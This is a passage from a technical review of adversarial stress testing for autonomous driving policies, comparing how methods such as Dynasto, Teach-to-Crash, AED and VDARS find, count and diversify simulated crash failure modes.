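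Reviewers need to be able to say they are unsure. In *Bug2Scenario*, two doctoral students watched new versions of known failures and judged whether each still failed by the same mechanism. They put 34 of 180 runs in a middle category for partial or borderline cases. Without that category, the share of matches could have been anywhere from 36 to 55 percent, depending on how they classified those runs.

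Warner and colleagues tried a more mechanical check. They averaged the sensor errors in each of their three groups of truck crashes, and replaying those averages caused crashes in every scenario they tested. The averages therefore capture something that makes the truck fail, but the three groups may not be three separate weaknesses, because all three patterns of error could trigger the same one.

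### What Dynasto found

Dynasto reports finding 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the trained adversary alone on the same budget. Clustering grouped about 200 distinct failures into about 12 failure modes for each tested driving policy.

It also found about 50 percent more clusters than the trained adversary alone, and about 20 percent more than a version that trained the adversary and searched for starting conditions at the same time. Some of this gain may come from having more crashes, since a larger collection tends to contain more kinds. The comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of more varied starting conditions.

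Random starting conditions produced nearly as much variety as the genetic algorithm, which found about 10 percent more clusters on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the second policy, the genetic algorithm found 31 percent more failures than random search, so its extra crashes were mostly of kinds that random search had also found. With only about ten repetitions per method, the experiment could have missed a modest real advantage. Still, a tester who mainly wants variety could reasonably try random starting conditions first, since they are much easier to set up.

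### Why 404 and 12 cannot be compared

*Teach-to-Crash*, the language-model method that places two cars around a tested car, reports about 404 "failure clusters" per search. That is over 30 times Dynasto's number, but the two are counts of different things, so the ratio doesn't show that *Teach-to-Crash* found 30 times as many weaknesses.

A Teach-to-Crash plan divides one minute into six ten-second segments. For each segment, it assigns each of the two other cars a target speed and one of eight positions around the tested car. The list of these positions and speeds, with speeds grouped into 10 mph bands, is the plan's fingerprint. Each distinct fingerprint that leads to a collision counts as one cluster.

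With eight positions and seven speed bands, each of the 12 entries has 56 possible values. This allows about 10²¹ fingerprints, so two plans will almost always differ. The searches averaged 409 collisions each when the tested car drove at up to 60 miles per hour and 407 when it drove at about 48, and around 99 percent of collisions counted as a new cluster.

Many of those differences could not have affected the crash. The average collision came 17 to 19 seconds into the run, before the last four segments had begun. Two plans that differ only after the first 20 seconds can produce the same crash at second 17 and still count as two clusters.

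Fingerprints are useful for the narrower purpose of detecting when a search repeats plans. At the higher speed, a genetic algorithm working on the same grid of positions kept returning to the same plans, producing only 236 distinct fingerprints per search. But unlike Dynasto's codes, which describe what happened on the road, a fingerprint describes what the adversaries were told to do.

The closest equivalent to the 404 is therefore Dynasto's 200 distinct failures, before clustering. The comparison is still loose because the simulators, the tested policies, the number of adversaries and the treatment of invalid failures all differ. Dynasto removes invalid failures before counting, while Teach-to-Crash counts every collision and separately checks whether the tested car had room to swerve or stop. By that check, only 40 percent of its collisions were avoidable at the higher speed and 80 percent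 at the lower.

Dynasto's results contain about 200 distinct failures, which can be grouped into 12 clusters, five patterns that the researchers describe in words, or two broad families (unsafe sideways movement and inadequate braking). An engineer deciding which team should investigate may need only the two families, while someone checking a repair may want all 200 failures. Because the number of failure modes depends on the grouping rule, a count means little without that rule, and comparing two methods requires applying the same rule to both sets of recordings.

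### Similar movements and different causes

Engineers usually want to know how many separate faults they have to fix. Software testers faced this problem earlier and had a good way to settle it. If a particular repair makes a crash disappear, the fault it removed caused that crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) applied this test to 57,142 crashes that a popular tool had labelled unique and found that nine repairs accounted for all of them.

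A second method compared crashes by the chain of program functions running at the time. It still counted each fault about 46 times on average, and it also made the opposite mistake of grouping different faults together. Roughly 16 percent of its labels for one fault's crashes also appeared on crashes from another. In five cases, the label was shared by a fault's only crash, so removing duplicates would have deleted the only evidence of that fault. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes both kinds of error in recent tests of firmware, the software built into devices.

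Causes are harder to find in driving software. An error in detecting a pedestrian can pass through prediction and planning before the car does anything visibly wrong. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that a failed run rarely stops where the fault occurred. According to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), the diagnostic tool ROCAS reruns a crash many times, changing the software and the physical conditions to narrow down what the crash depends on.

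Bug2Scenario offers some evidence of how often similar runs fail for different reasons. It gave a language model a description of each failure's cause and instructions to preserve that cause while changing details such as the weather or another car's position. Of 180 new runs, 94 triggered some failure, but reviewers could firmly confirm the original cause in only 65. In one case, when the prompt named only the type of failure, the new run produced a red-light violation instead of the original collision with another car.

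Dynasto groups crashes by their visible events, but its codes record only when the adversary brakes, not when the tested car does. A crash where the tested car brakes too late can therefore have the same sequence as one where it never brakes, even if their causes differ. The first car may need a better estimate of stopping distance, while the second may not have learned to treat the car ahead as a danger.

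A tester could adapt the repair test by changing one behaviour of the tested car, such as making it brake whenever the gap becomes unsafe, and then replaying every stored crash with the adversary's actions unchanged. Crashes that disappear together may share a cause. The evidence is weaker than in ordinary software because a car that brakes early is no longer where the adversary's later actions would have hit it, and some crashes will disappear for that reason alone.

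### Crashes that are not on the list

A fixed list of crash types makes results easy to compare, but a program can recognise only the listed types. Qiu and colleagues used three types, two kinds of lane-change crash and rear-end collisions, which do not include a car hitting a pedestrian. In Dynasto, a crash with none of the eight listed events is recorded as a row of zeros followed by 999. A car that drifts out of its lane and a car that speeds into slower traffic would both be recorded this way, and the grouping would treat them as near-identical if they took about the same time.

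Reimann and colleagues measured how much a standard list of situations can miss. They translated the main-road situations in ISO 34502 that involve two vehicles into temporal logic and searched for them in 32,398 recordings from real traffic in which two cars came dangerously close, mostly without crashing. Read literally, the list matched 74 percent of the recordings. For example, the standard defines slowing down by comparing the two cars' speeds, so a car that braked hard while still going faster than the one behind didn't count. With looser definitions the list matched 96 percent, and 1,259 recordings still didn't fit any situation on it.

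Some situations on the list also overlap. A car that cuts in while travelling slightly slower than the car behind can match both the cut-in and the slowing-down situation. Reimann and colleagues conclude that the standard's descriptions are not adequate for classifying events, and note that it was meant to cover the dangers rather than sort them. A tester who uses such a list to count failures has to decide which label takes priority when more than one fits, and should keep a separate category for crashes that match none.

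## Rewarding the adversary for new failures

Once a tester can measure how different two failures are, the simplest remedy for collapse is to reward the adversary more for a failure unlike those already found. Corso and colleagues tried this in their crosswalk scenario by supplementing the usual adaptive stress testing reward with a bonus for unfamiliar paths.

### The trajectory-dissimilarity reward

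The search keeps an archive of the failures it has found. When a new run ends in failure, the search compares the path in that run with the path in each archived failure.

Two runs rarely last equally long, so the program cuts each path into the same number of consecutive segments, n. It replaces each segment with its centre, which is the average of the positions in it. It then measures the distance between the two first centres, between the two second centres and so on, and takes the average:

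D = (1/n) × (|c₁ − c₁′| + |c₂ − c₂′| + … + |cₙ − cₙ′|)

Suppose a pedestrian's positions along a crosswalk, in metres, are 0, 1, 2, 3 in one run and 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 in a longer one. If each run is split into two segments, the centres are 0.5 and 2.5 for the first run and 1 and 5 for the longer one. The distances between corresponding centres are 0.5 and 2.5, so D, their mean, is 1.5 metres.

The bonus is the average of D over the stored failures, multiplied by a constant γ that the tester chooses. The average includes at most the k failures with the highest total reward, where k is the number of failures the tester asked for. The rest of the reward stays the same. Only failures earn the bonus, so the adversary can't collect it by moving around harmlessly.

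Speed has almost no effect on this measure. A pedestrian who pauses after every step, with positions 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, takes twice as long as the one in the first run but has the same two centres. D is therefore zero, even though a car might stop for one pedestrian and hit the other.

### Three failure modes instead of one

Corso and colleagues tested the bonus on the scene with two cars and two pedestrians. They ran a tree search with each reward for the same number of iterations and asked for 25 failures. Both searches returned all 25:

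| Failure mode | Standard reward | Dissimilarity reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian walks up to the stopped lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car brakes too weakly for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

The paper gives one set of 25 failures for each reward, so readers can't tell how much the split would vary between searches or whether a longer standard search would have found the other two modes.

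Fifteen of the 25 failures were still the pedestrian's fault. A pedestrian can approach a stopped car along many different paths, and the bonus rewards the differences between these paths even though the car did nothing wrong.

The rule-based reward from the same paper would help with that, but Corso and colleagues tested it separately, on the scene with one pedestrian and with a neural-network adversary. This reward uses rules from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The tester sets the share of time steps in which the car must break them before a collision counts. In most of the collisions found with this reward, the car broke the rules for over a quarter of the run. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work. A combined reward would probably have rejected most of the 15 pedestrian-caused failures, so that more of the search went to finding failures in the other two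 modes.

Two of the same researchers, Du and Driggs-Campbell, continued this work in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019). They again added driving knowledge to the reward for a tree search in a crosswalk scenario, and reported more diverse failures than the standard method found.

Du and Driggs-Campbell's later paper, *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023), moved from unfamiliar failures to dangerous ones. They tested a neural-network driver on a three-lane highway. At each step, the adversary chose one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight nearest cars, for a total of 390,625 combinations. There was no ready estimate of how likely each combination was, so they dropped likelihood from the reward. People labelled moments from sample runs as dangerous or safe, and a second neural network learned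 to predict the labels. The reward used this prediction when the second network was confident and the gap to the car ahead when it was not.

In one of two starting arrangements, the tested car broke the safety rules in a median of 32 percent of time steps, up from 21 percent with a reward based on the gap alone. Du and Driggs-Campbell also call the new failures more diverse, because this share varied more from run to run. That is weak evidence of different failure modes, since two crashes with the same cause can have very different shares, and a rear-end crash can have the same share as a bad lane change.

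### Average distance can reward a duplicate

Suppose a single number, such as a position along the road, describes each failure, and the archive holds one failure at 0 and one at 10. The next failure could repeat the one at 10, fall halfway between the two, or lie far outside them:

| New failure | Average distance to the archive | Distance to the nearest stored failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 10, a duplicate | 5 | 0 |
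| At 5, new | 5 | 5 |
| At 20, new | 15 | 10 |

The average distance gives every position from 0 to 10 a bonus of 5, so the duplicate earns as much as the new failure at 5. Using the nearest distance instead gives the new failure a larger bonus than the duplicate.

Average distance is a worse measure of novelty when the archive is uneven. If the archive holds nine failures at 0 and one at 10, a second failure at 10 has an average distance of 9, while a new kind of failure at 5 has an average distance of only 5. The adversary then gets more reward for repeating the rarer of two known failures than for finding a third.

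Both measures favour the extreme failure at 20, but they differ once it is in the archive. With failures stored at 0, 10 and 20, another one at 20 has a nearest distance of zero, but its average distance is 10, still more than the 8.3 for a failure at 5. Average distance is a convex function of position, so over any range it is highest at one of the ends, and rewarding it gives the adversary no incentive to find failures in the middle.

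Corso and colleagues used the average and still found all three modes, possibly because, when one mode dominates the archive, moving away from the average failure also means moving away from that mode. The flaw matters more later in a search, when the archive already holds several modes and the tester is looking for one that lies between them.

### The reward changes during the search

The adversary may receive a large bonus when it first finds a failure and none when it finds the same failure again, because the archive already contains it. But most learning methods assume that the reward for a given run stays the same.

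Tree search rates each branch partly by the average reward of the runs that have passed through it. Suppose a branch leads to crash B, which earns a bonus of 8 the first time and nothing after that. After four visits the branch has an average bonus of 2, so it still looks worth trying, even though the next visit will earn nothing.

Another difficulty is that a neural-network adversary observes positions and speeds on the road, but not the archive. Crash B gets a reward of 8 in one batch and 0 in a later one, and nothing in the observations explains the difference. The adversary may then abandon B and return to A. A is also in the archive, but training can steer the adversary away from A only by giving A zero reward for a while. If the archive has a size limit and drops A to make room, A counts as new again and the cycle can start over.

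Testers can reduce these problems by holding the archive fixed during each round of training and recalculating old rewards whenever it changes. They can also add a summary of the archive to the adversary's observations, though the network then has more to learn.

Even when the bonus works, the adversary may produce only the latest kind of crash by the end of training. The archive contains the variety of failures, so a tester should save failures throughout training instead of sampling only the final policy.

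### Unusual driving and the size of the bonus

An adversary can also earn a reward for distance from earlier failures without finding a new fault. A car that weaves across its lane before cutting in follows a new path, but if the tested car still brakes too late, the adversary has only found the same fault again.

*Teach-to-Crash* reports an example of this gap between unusual scenarios and different crashes. ChatScene, one of the methods it compares, scored 0.52 for novelty, which measures how much a method's scenarios differ from its earlier ones, and Teach-to-Crash scored 0.54. But ChatScene's scenarios produced only 199 distinct crash-causing plans per search, while Teach-to-Crash's produced 405. Much of the variety in ChatScene's scenarios disappeared when the program turned them into driving.

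The likelihood term in adaptive stress testing discourages strange behaviour, but how strongly depends on γ. In Koren and colleagues' one-car study, the scores of the collisions spanned about 160 points. With γ set to 1, a new failure 5 metres from the archive earns a bonus of 5, which can't compensate for a much less likely run. With γ set to 100, the bonus is 500, which outweighs the whole range, so the likelihood term no longer keeps the adversary from behaving strangely. A suitable value depends on the scene and the units of the descriptor, so the tester has to try several.

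Another option is to treat the likelihood of failure and the diversity of the tests as separate objectives instead of adding them together. *The Pursuit of Diversity* introduces INDAGO-Nexus, an evolutionary search that does this. Such a search keeps a candidate unless another one is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, so a very different scenario with a moderate chance of failure can survive alongside a familiar one that nearly always fails. *The Pursuit of Diversity* reports up to 83 percent more unique failures for a self-driving car than an earlier version that searched only for failures, and up to 40 percent more for a parking agent. The tester still has to choose the measure of diversity, so a poor descriptor would cause the same trouble here.

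### Curiosity bonuses

A curiosity bonus rewards the adversary for reaching unfamiliar situations and needs no archive. One common version is random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains, it uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs.

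The random network's output is an arbitrary target that the other network learns to match over repeated visits. Suppose the random network outputs 0.7 for some arrangement of cars and the learning network outputs 0.2. The bonus is the squared difference, 0.5², or 0.25. After many visits to similar arrangements, the learning network outputs 0.65, and the bonus falls to 0.0025.

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in CureFuzz, a fuzzer that makes small changes to starting conditions. It measures a run's novelty as the average bonus over its steps. CureFuzz is more likely to alter starting conditions that led to novel runs, to poor performance by the tested policy, or to very different endings after a small change. It records starting conditions that cause crashes but doesn't return them to the pool, so it doesn't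 spend time altering them. CureFuzz found more distinct crashes than an earlier fuzzer, MDPFuzz, on every system tested.

Averaging the novelty bonus over a whole run can hide a new crash. If 95 steps are familiar, with a bonus of 0.0025 each, and the last five are new, with 0.25 each, the average is about 0.015. A run that is slightly unfamiliar throughout, at 0.02 per step, ranks higher even if it ends in a crash the adversary has already found.

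The timing of the bonus also matters when the adversary is trained by reinforcement learning. Suppose a crash earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while unfamiliar driving earns a bonus of 0.1 per step. Twenty more steps of unfamiliar but harmless driving then add 2, so the adversary gets more reward by delaying the crash. The bonus also shrinks as situations become familiar. Once it is close to zero everywhere, the adversary is again driven mainly by the original reward, which favors repeating a single crash.

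*VCAT* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2024) trained an adversarial car with a curiosity bonus at three simulated junctions. It first trained a network to estimate how well the tested car was likely to do from each situation, then measured novelty using that network's internal features instead of raw positions. This should make the bonus more sensitive to changes that affect the tested car.

The crash rate fell early in training and then rose to a high level, as expected if the adversary explored before settling on attacks. In one scenario, several standard learning methods struggled to cause any crashes. Cai and colleagues describe this as mode collapse, but failing to find a crash is a different problem from finding the same crash repeatedly. A higher crash rate is evidence that curiosity helped the adversary find crashes, but not that it found a wider variety of them.

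### Returning to promising situations

Go-Explore seeks unfamiliar situations without a curiosity bonus. The version in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* stores situations in cells. To start a run, the program picks a cell, replays the actions that led to it, and tries random actions from there. It favours cells that have led to high rewards and cells it has rarely visited. When a run reaches a cell that is already stored, the program keeps whichever route scored better.

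The study compared Go-Explore with tree search and a neural-network adversary on three versions of a one-pedestrian crosswalk. In the easiest version, which included the distance term, all three methods found failures, and Go-Explore performed worst. The second version removed the distance term and started the pedestrian further away. The neural network found no failures in it, and the failures tree search found were more likely than Go-Explore's. The last version halved the length of each time step, so a run had up to 100 steps instead of 50, and only Go-Explore found a failure.

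These results measure how likely the best failure was, not how many kinds of failure each method found. The way cells are defined may even reduce variety. The program treats the simulator as a black box and has no access to positions, so it defines each cell by the step number and a rounded version of the latest action. Two simulations therefore share a cell at step 20 if the pedestrian's acceleration and the sensor errors are the same, even if the pedestrian is at the kerb in one and in front of the car in the other. The program keeps only the better-scoring route, and the discarded one might have led to a different crash. If the simulator reveals positions and speeds, a tester can define cells by those instead.

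A further stage trains a neural network using the best failure found. Training starts near the end of the run that led to that failure, then moves the starting point backwards to look for a more likely version. This improved the likelihood of the failures from all three methods, but searching around one known failure is a poor way to find a different one.

### Learning several distinguishable skills

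A single adversary can learn several behaviours if it receives a label that selects between them. Eysenbach and colleagues introduced one such method, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), in 2018. DIAYN draws the label, a skill number, at the start of each run and gives it to the policy. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to identify the skill from the situations the policy reaches.

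*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) breaks the objective into three parts. The situations should reveal as much as possible about the skill, the actions in any one situation should reveal as little as possible about it, and the actions should be as random as possible. Skills must therefore lead to different situations, so a steering movement that has no effect on the situation doesn't count as a difference.

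The policy's reward is usually the logarithm of the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill, minus the logarithm of that skill's probability before the run. With five equally likely skills, a discriminator that cannot distinguish them assigns the correct one a probability of 20 percent, and the reward is zero. If it assigns 90 percent, the reward is log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5.

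The skill number partly solves the problem of the hidden archive, since the adversary can see which behaviour it should produce and doesn't have to give up one crash to learn another. But this reward doesn't depend on whether the tested car fails, so five skills could be five harmless ways of driving past it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* reports a similar result in a navigation task, where none of the learned skills reached the goal. A tester would need to add a reward for valid failures and apply the discriminator to the crash descriptor instead of to every situation along the way.

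Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried DIAYN with five skills in simulated traffic where one shared policy drove all the cars (*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*). The resulting policy reached its goal without a collision in 98.36 percent of cases, compared with 99.29 percent after ordinary training. They argue that DIAYN makes behaviours easy to tell apart without making them relevant to safety. However, they measured how well the policy drives, not how many failures a DIAYN adversary could find.

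Their own method rewards half the cars for making the three nearest cars less certain how to act. It measures uncertainty by running the policy five times with random parts of the network switched off and comparing the outputs. Failures were more common when uncertainty was higher, occurring in 15 percent of the most uncertain cases and 1 percent of the least uncertain. The trained policy scored 99.41 percent. The score was 99.18 percent when the cars had no information about their own roles. That was no better than ordinary training, which supports telling an adversary which behaviour to produce.

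As the other drivers learn to handle one kind of pressure, it stops confusing them, and the probing cars have to find another. But if the tested driving policy stays fixed, a situation that confuses it will keep confusing it, so the adversary could collect the same reward indefinitely. The tester would still need an archive or some other penalty for repetition.

### Rewarding differences in a chosen descriptor

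More recent methods compare short lists of driving features instead of whole paths. *MAPLE* (Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues, May 2026) trains a driving model alongside eight planners that control nearby traffic. It describes each planned path by eight features, including average acceleration, the shortest time to a possible collision, the timing of lane changes and compliance with traffic lights. It then puts the features on comparable scales, adds up the differences between each pair of planners, and rewards a high average across all pairs.

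MAPLE uses this bonus to make traffic more varied, not to find failures. Its reward penalises collisions, and its aim is to train a better driver. Adding the diversity bonus raised the driving score from 83.4 to 85.2 and the share of routes completed without failure from 66.9 to 67.5 percent. These results support using varied traffic for training, but they are not evidence that the bonus would uncover more failure modes.

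The average over pairs has the same weakness as Corso and colleagues' average over the archive. If four planners are at 0 and four are at 1 on a feature scaled from 0 to 1, the average difference between pairs is 0.57. If all eight are evenly spaced, it is 0.43, so the bonus is larger for two clusters than for eight different behaviours. With several features, the planners can split differently on each one, so they need not be duplicates, but the bonus still pushes them towards the extremes.

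To turn this into a search for failures, a tester would remove the collision penalty, choose features of the crash such as impact angle and the order of manoeuvres, and give the bonus only for valid failures. Basing the bonus on distance to the nearest neighbour would then reward each planner for moving away from the one it most resembles.

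## Training several adversaries for different failures

An adversary that earns a bonus for new failures may have to give up one crash to learn the next. Several adversaries can each keep the crash they have learned, but they may all learn the same one. A tester can rely on chance to make them differ, forbid each new adversary to repeat earlier crashes, train a group together and push its members to behave differently, or assign each one a specific kind of crash.

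Each extra adversary requires another training run, which in AED takes 10 million simulated steps. That is practical in a two-dimensional simulator but not for a driving policy that works from camera images. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) needed about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor to render a 65-frame clip. At that rate, 10 million frames would take over 200,000 hours. They instead attacked a lightweight copy of each planner that takes the positions of other cars as input, and rendered only the 50 scenes they kept.

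### Different seeds

Repeating the same training with different seeds needs no new design, and the runs can be done in parallel. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), which attacks the walking controllers of four-legged robots, reports that each run settled on one attack. It objects to relying on seeds because the tester cannot control which attack comes next. If 19 of every 20 runs end in crash A, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing anything else, or 590 million steps at AED's 10 million steps per run.

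Some work on retraining relies on the same kind of chance. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) expected their adversaries to diverge because a robot that learns to resist one becomes vulnerable to another. A fixed driving policy doesn't create this pressure because it never learns to resist any adversary.

### Excluding earlier failures

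A tester who knows about crash A can train the second adversary to avoid repeating it. If this works, two runs find what might take 59 runs to find by chance.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, train policies one after another in games and control tasks. They check how likely the earlier policies would have been to produce each new run. The new policy gets the ordinary reward if the run is different enough, and otherwise gets a reward for being different. A tester who trained driving adversaries this way would not have to balance a novelty bonus against the reward for crashing, but would still have to decide how different a run must be.

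A likelihood check can count a small delay as a new strategy. Suppose the first adversary brakes at step 20 with probability 0.99. If the second waits until step 21, the first adversary's policy gives its choice at step 20 a probability of only 0.01, which makes its run about 100 times less likely under that policy than if it had braked at step 20. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) compares the situations two policies visit rather than the actions they take. The short delay would then hardly matter, but an odd route to the same crash would still count as new.

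Each adversary also can't start training until the previous one finishes, and the remaining failures tend to be harder to find. Ten million steps may be plenty to find crash A but far too few to find the fourth failure.

### Stein variational policy gradient

Liu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2017), in *Stein Variational Policy Gradient*, train a group of policies together and push them apart. Write θᵢ for the network weights of adversary i, J(θᵢ) for its expected reward and n for the number of adversaries. Each update moves θᵢ by a small multiple of

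(1/n) × sum over j of [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) × ∇J(θⱼ)/T + ∇k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ].

The function k measures how close two sets of weights are. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. ∇ is the direction in θⱼ that increases a quantity fastest. The first term moves the adversary towards a higher reward, using its own experience and, with less weight, that of its neighbours. The second term pushes it away from those neighbours. A higher temperature T weakens the first term, so the second has more influence.

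Like an entropy bonus, the method targets probabilities proportional to e^(reward/T), but it applies them to whole sets of policy weights. In the experiments, a temperature of T = 10 worked best. At 100, the policies pushed each other too far apart to learn well, and near 0 they trained almost independently. A tester can't simply reuse T = 10, because some of the tasks in those experiments had total rewards in the hundreds. If a crash earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, then at T = 10 an adversary that always causes a crash is only about 1.1 times as probable as one that never does.

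The push also weakens as the policies separate. The formula for k adjusts its width to the median distance between policies. With 16 policies, the push between two policies at the median distance is about one third divided by that distance, so it halves when the median distance doubles.

A bigger problem for a tester is that the repulsion acts on network weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's behavior. Two adversaries can therefore have very different weights and still cause the same crash, although *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) describes the repulsion as preventing mode collapse.

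The original experiments give only modest evidence of varied behaviour. The researchers trained 16 policies on standard control problems, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. In a plot of the situations visited, the four best policies looked different from each other, while three of the four best from independent training looked alike. The researchers judged this by eye and warned that reducing the data to two dimensions may have distorted it.

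Each policy used 10,000 samples per update, and the harder problems ran for up to 1,000 updates, so a group of 16 used up to 160 million samples, as many as 16 independent runs of the same length. Pushing the policies apart therefore requires little extra simulation, but a tester who wants different crashes should measure how similar the crashes are. The tester usually can't calculate from the simulator how a small change in weights would alter a crash, so the difference would have to be part of the reward, as it is for MAPLE's planners.

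### One adversary for each named crash

Giving each adversary its own target removes the need for a distance measure. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) trained an adversarial car separately on two rewards, one for collisions and one for driving off the road. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* obtained falls, self-collisions and overloaded knee motors by changing the weights of the terms in its reward. Such rewards need some care to write, because in the same paper an adversary trained on the reverse of the robot's own reward made the robot walk badly but failed to make it fall.

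In AED, Qiu and colleagues use the language model GPT-4o for much of this work. The model receives a description of the road and the relevant code. For each crash type, it writes a summary with examples, reasons for holding the tested car responsible, and criteria for recognising the crash. It then writes six reward functions in code.

The researchers train an adversary on each of the six rewards, and a person watches videos of the results and picks the best one. For left-lane-change crashes, the chosen reward checks that the tested car was moving left before the collision and was at fault. It also limits how sharply the adversarial cars can steer and accelerate.

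Many unwanted crashes still occurred with this reward. In one highway test, 37 percent of the collected runs ended in the intended kind of crash, 1 percent in rear-end collisions, and 62 percent in crashes that did not count because the tested car was not responsible.

To filter these out, Qiu and colleagues train a second reward function, r̂, on pairs of runs. One run in each pair is a valid crash of the intended type. The other is an invalid crash or a crash of another type, which the adversaries with other targets help to supply. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals of r̂ over the steps of the two runs. The probability that the model prefers the intended crash is

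P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

and training minimises the sum of −log P over all pairs. If the totals are equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If R₁ is higher by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is lower by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

This preference learning labels each pair automatically, using the runs' type and validity to decide which one the model should prefer. A mistake in the criteria therefore carries over into the filter. The adversary then trains with both rewards and receives a penalty when r̂ identifies the wrong type. In the highway test, this raised the share of intended crashes to 89 percent.

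### AED and VDARS

Qiu and colleagues compared AED with VDARS, which uses one handwritten reward for every run. *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of VDARS called STARS. Its adversarial cars receive a reward of 10 when the tested car crashes and a penalty of 10.5 when they change lane or accelerate too sharply. They also receive a small reward for distance, to speed up training.

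The penalty for a single lane change is therefore larger than the reward for a crash. The adversarial cars do best by occupying awkward positions and waiting for the tested car to make a mistake. The penalty helps keep the blame on the tested car, but it discourages cutting in, an obvious way to provoke a rear-end crash.

The comparison covers three driving policies on a highway and a roundabout, with two or three adversarial cars. The policies are value iteration, which plans ahead using a simplified model of the road; robust value iteration, a more cautious version; and D3QN, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers trained each adversary for 10 million steps and repeated the training with three random seeds.

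These are some of the rates at which each method caused a crash of the given type for which the tested car was responsible, all with two adversarial cars:

| Road and tested policy | Crash type | VDARS | AED without filter | AED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway, value iteration | Left lane change | 34.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Highway, value iteration | Rear-end | 2.3% | 53.3% | 60.6% |
| Highway, D3QN | Left lane change | 25.8% | 73.9% | 90.0% |
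| Highway, D3QN | Rear-end | 1.9% | 13.9% | 31.1% |
| Roundabout, D3QN | Rear-end | 5.3% | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Roundabout, value iteration | Right lane change | 11.1% | 12.8% | 10.6% |
| Roundabout, robust value iteration | Right lane change | 12.2% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Roundabout, robust value iteration | Rear-end | 13.9% | 2.8% | 3.3% |

On the highway with two adversarial cars, VDARS caused left-lane-change crashes in 26 to 62 percent of runs and rear-end crashes in about 2 percent. AED raised the rear-end rate to between 31 and 64 percent. Most of that gain came from the separate rewards, though the filter helped in 29 of the 36 combinations of road, tested policy, number of cars and crash type.

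AED did worse than VDARS in four of the 36 combinations, all at the roundabout. Three of the gaps are under 2 percentage points and may be noise. AED's rates are nearly all multiples of 1 in 180, which suggests 180 test runs per combination. With that many runs, the value-iteration gap in the table is about one crash. The fourth gap, a drop from 13.9 to 3.3 percent, is much less likely to be noise.

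The rates also flatter AED in a less obvious way. In 11 of the 12 settings, the three VDARS rates add up to the overall crash rate that Liu, Mu and colleagues reported for one adversary. They are shares of the same runs, whereas each AED rate comes from a separate adversary that could spend all its runs on one type. A fairer comparison gives both methods 300 test runs, with 100 for each AED adversary:

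| Expected crashes in 300 runs, two adversarial cars | Left lane change | Right lane change | Rear-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway, value iteration: VDARS | 103 | 119 | 7 |
| Highway, value iteration: AED | 100 | 95 | 61 |
| Roundabout, robust value iteration: VDARS | 5 | 37 | 42 |
| Roundabout, robust value iteration: AED | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The AED counts may be slightly low, because they leave out any crashes an adversary caused of a type assigned to another adversary. On the highway, AED produces far more rear-end crashes but no more crashes of the other types. In this roundabout setting, the single VDARS adversary is clearly better, with 84 crashes to AED's 22.

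The two papers report different results for the twelfth setting, the roundabout with D3QN and three adversarial cars. Qiu and colleagues give VDARS a rate of zero for all three types, while Liu, Mu and colleagues report crashes in 20.75 percent of runs. Those crashes may have fallen outside the three types, or one of the papers may contain an error. AED's apparent advantage in this setting is therefore weak evidence that it outperforms VDARS.

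AED also uses more simulation. If all six candidate rewards for each crash type get a full training run, three crash types need 18 runs, and training with the filter adds three more. These 21 runs take 210 million steps, compared with 30 million for three VDARS runs. A tester who can reuse the chosen rewards on other driving policies does not need to repeat the selection.

### The diversity score

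Qiu and colleagues measure diversity over three training runs. The most common type of valid crash in the first run adds 1 to the score. For each later run, they ignore the types already counted, find the most common remaining type and add its share of that run's valid crashes, so the maximum score is 3.

If each run of VDARS on the highway with value iteration and two adversarial cars matched the average rates, the total score would be 1.48, even though every run contained all three types of crash. Right-lane-change crashes would contribute 1, left-lane-change crashes 0.45 and rear-end crashes 0.03.

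Even an adversary that split its crashes equally among the three types would score only 1 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 1.67. Three adversaries would score 3 if each caused only one type and no two caused the same type. The score therefore favours a set of narrow adversaries over one that causes every type of crash.

AED receives a different target in each of the three runs, while VDARS repeats the same reward, so the comparison's design makes AED more likely to find all three types. An adversary can still fail to produce its target, however. At the roundabout with D3QN and three adversarial cars, AED caused no left-lane-change crashes, so it could have found at most two of the three types there.

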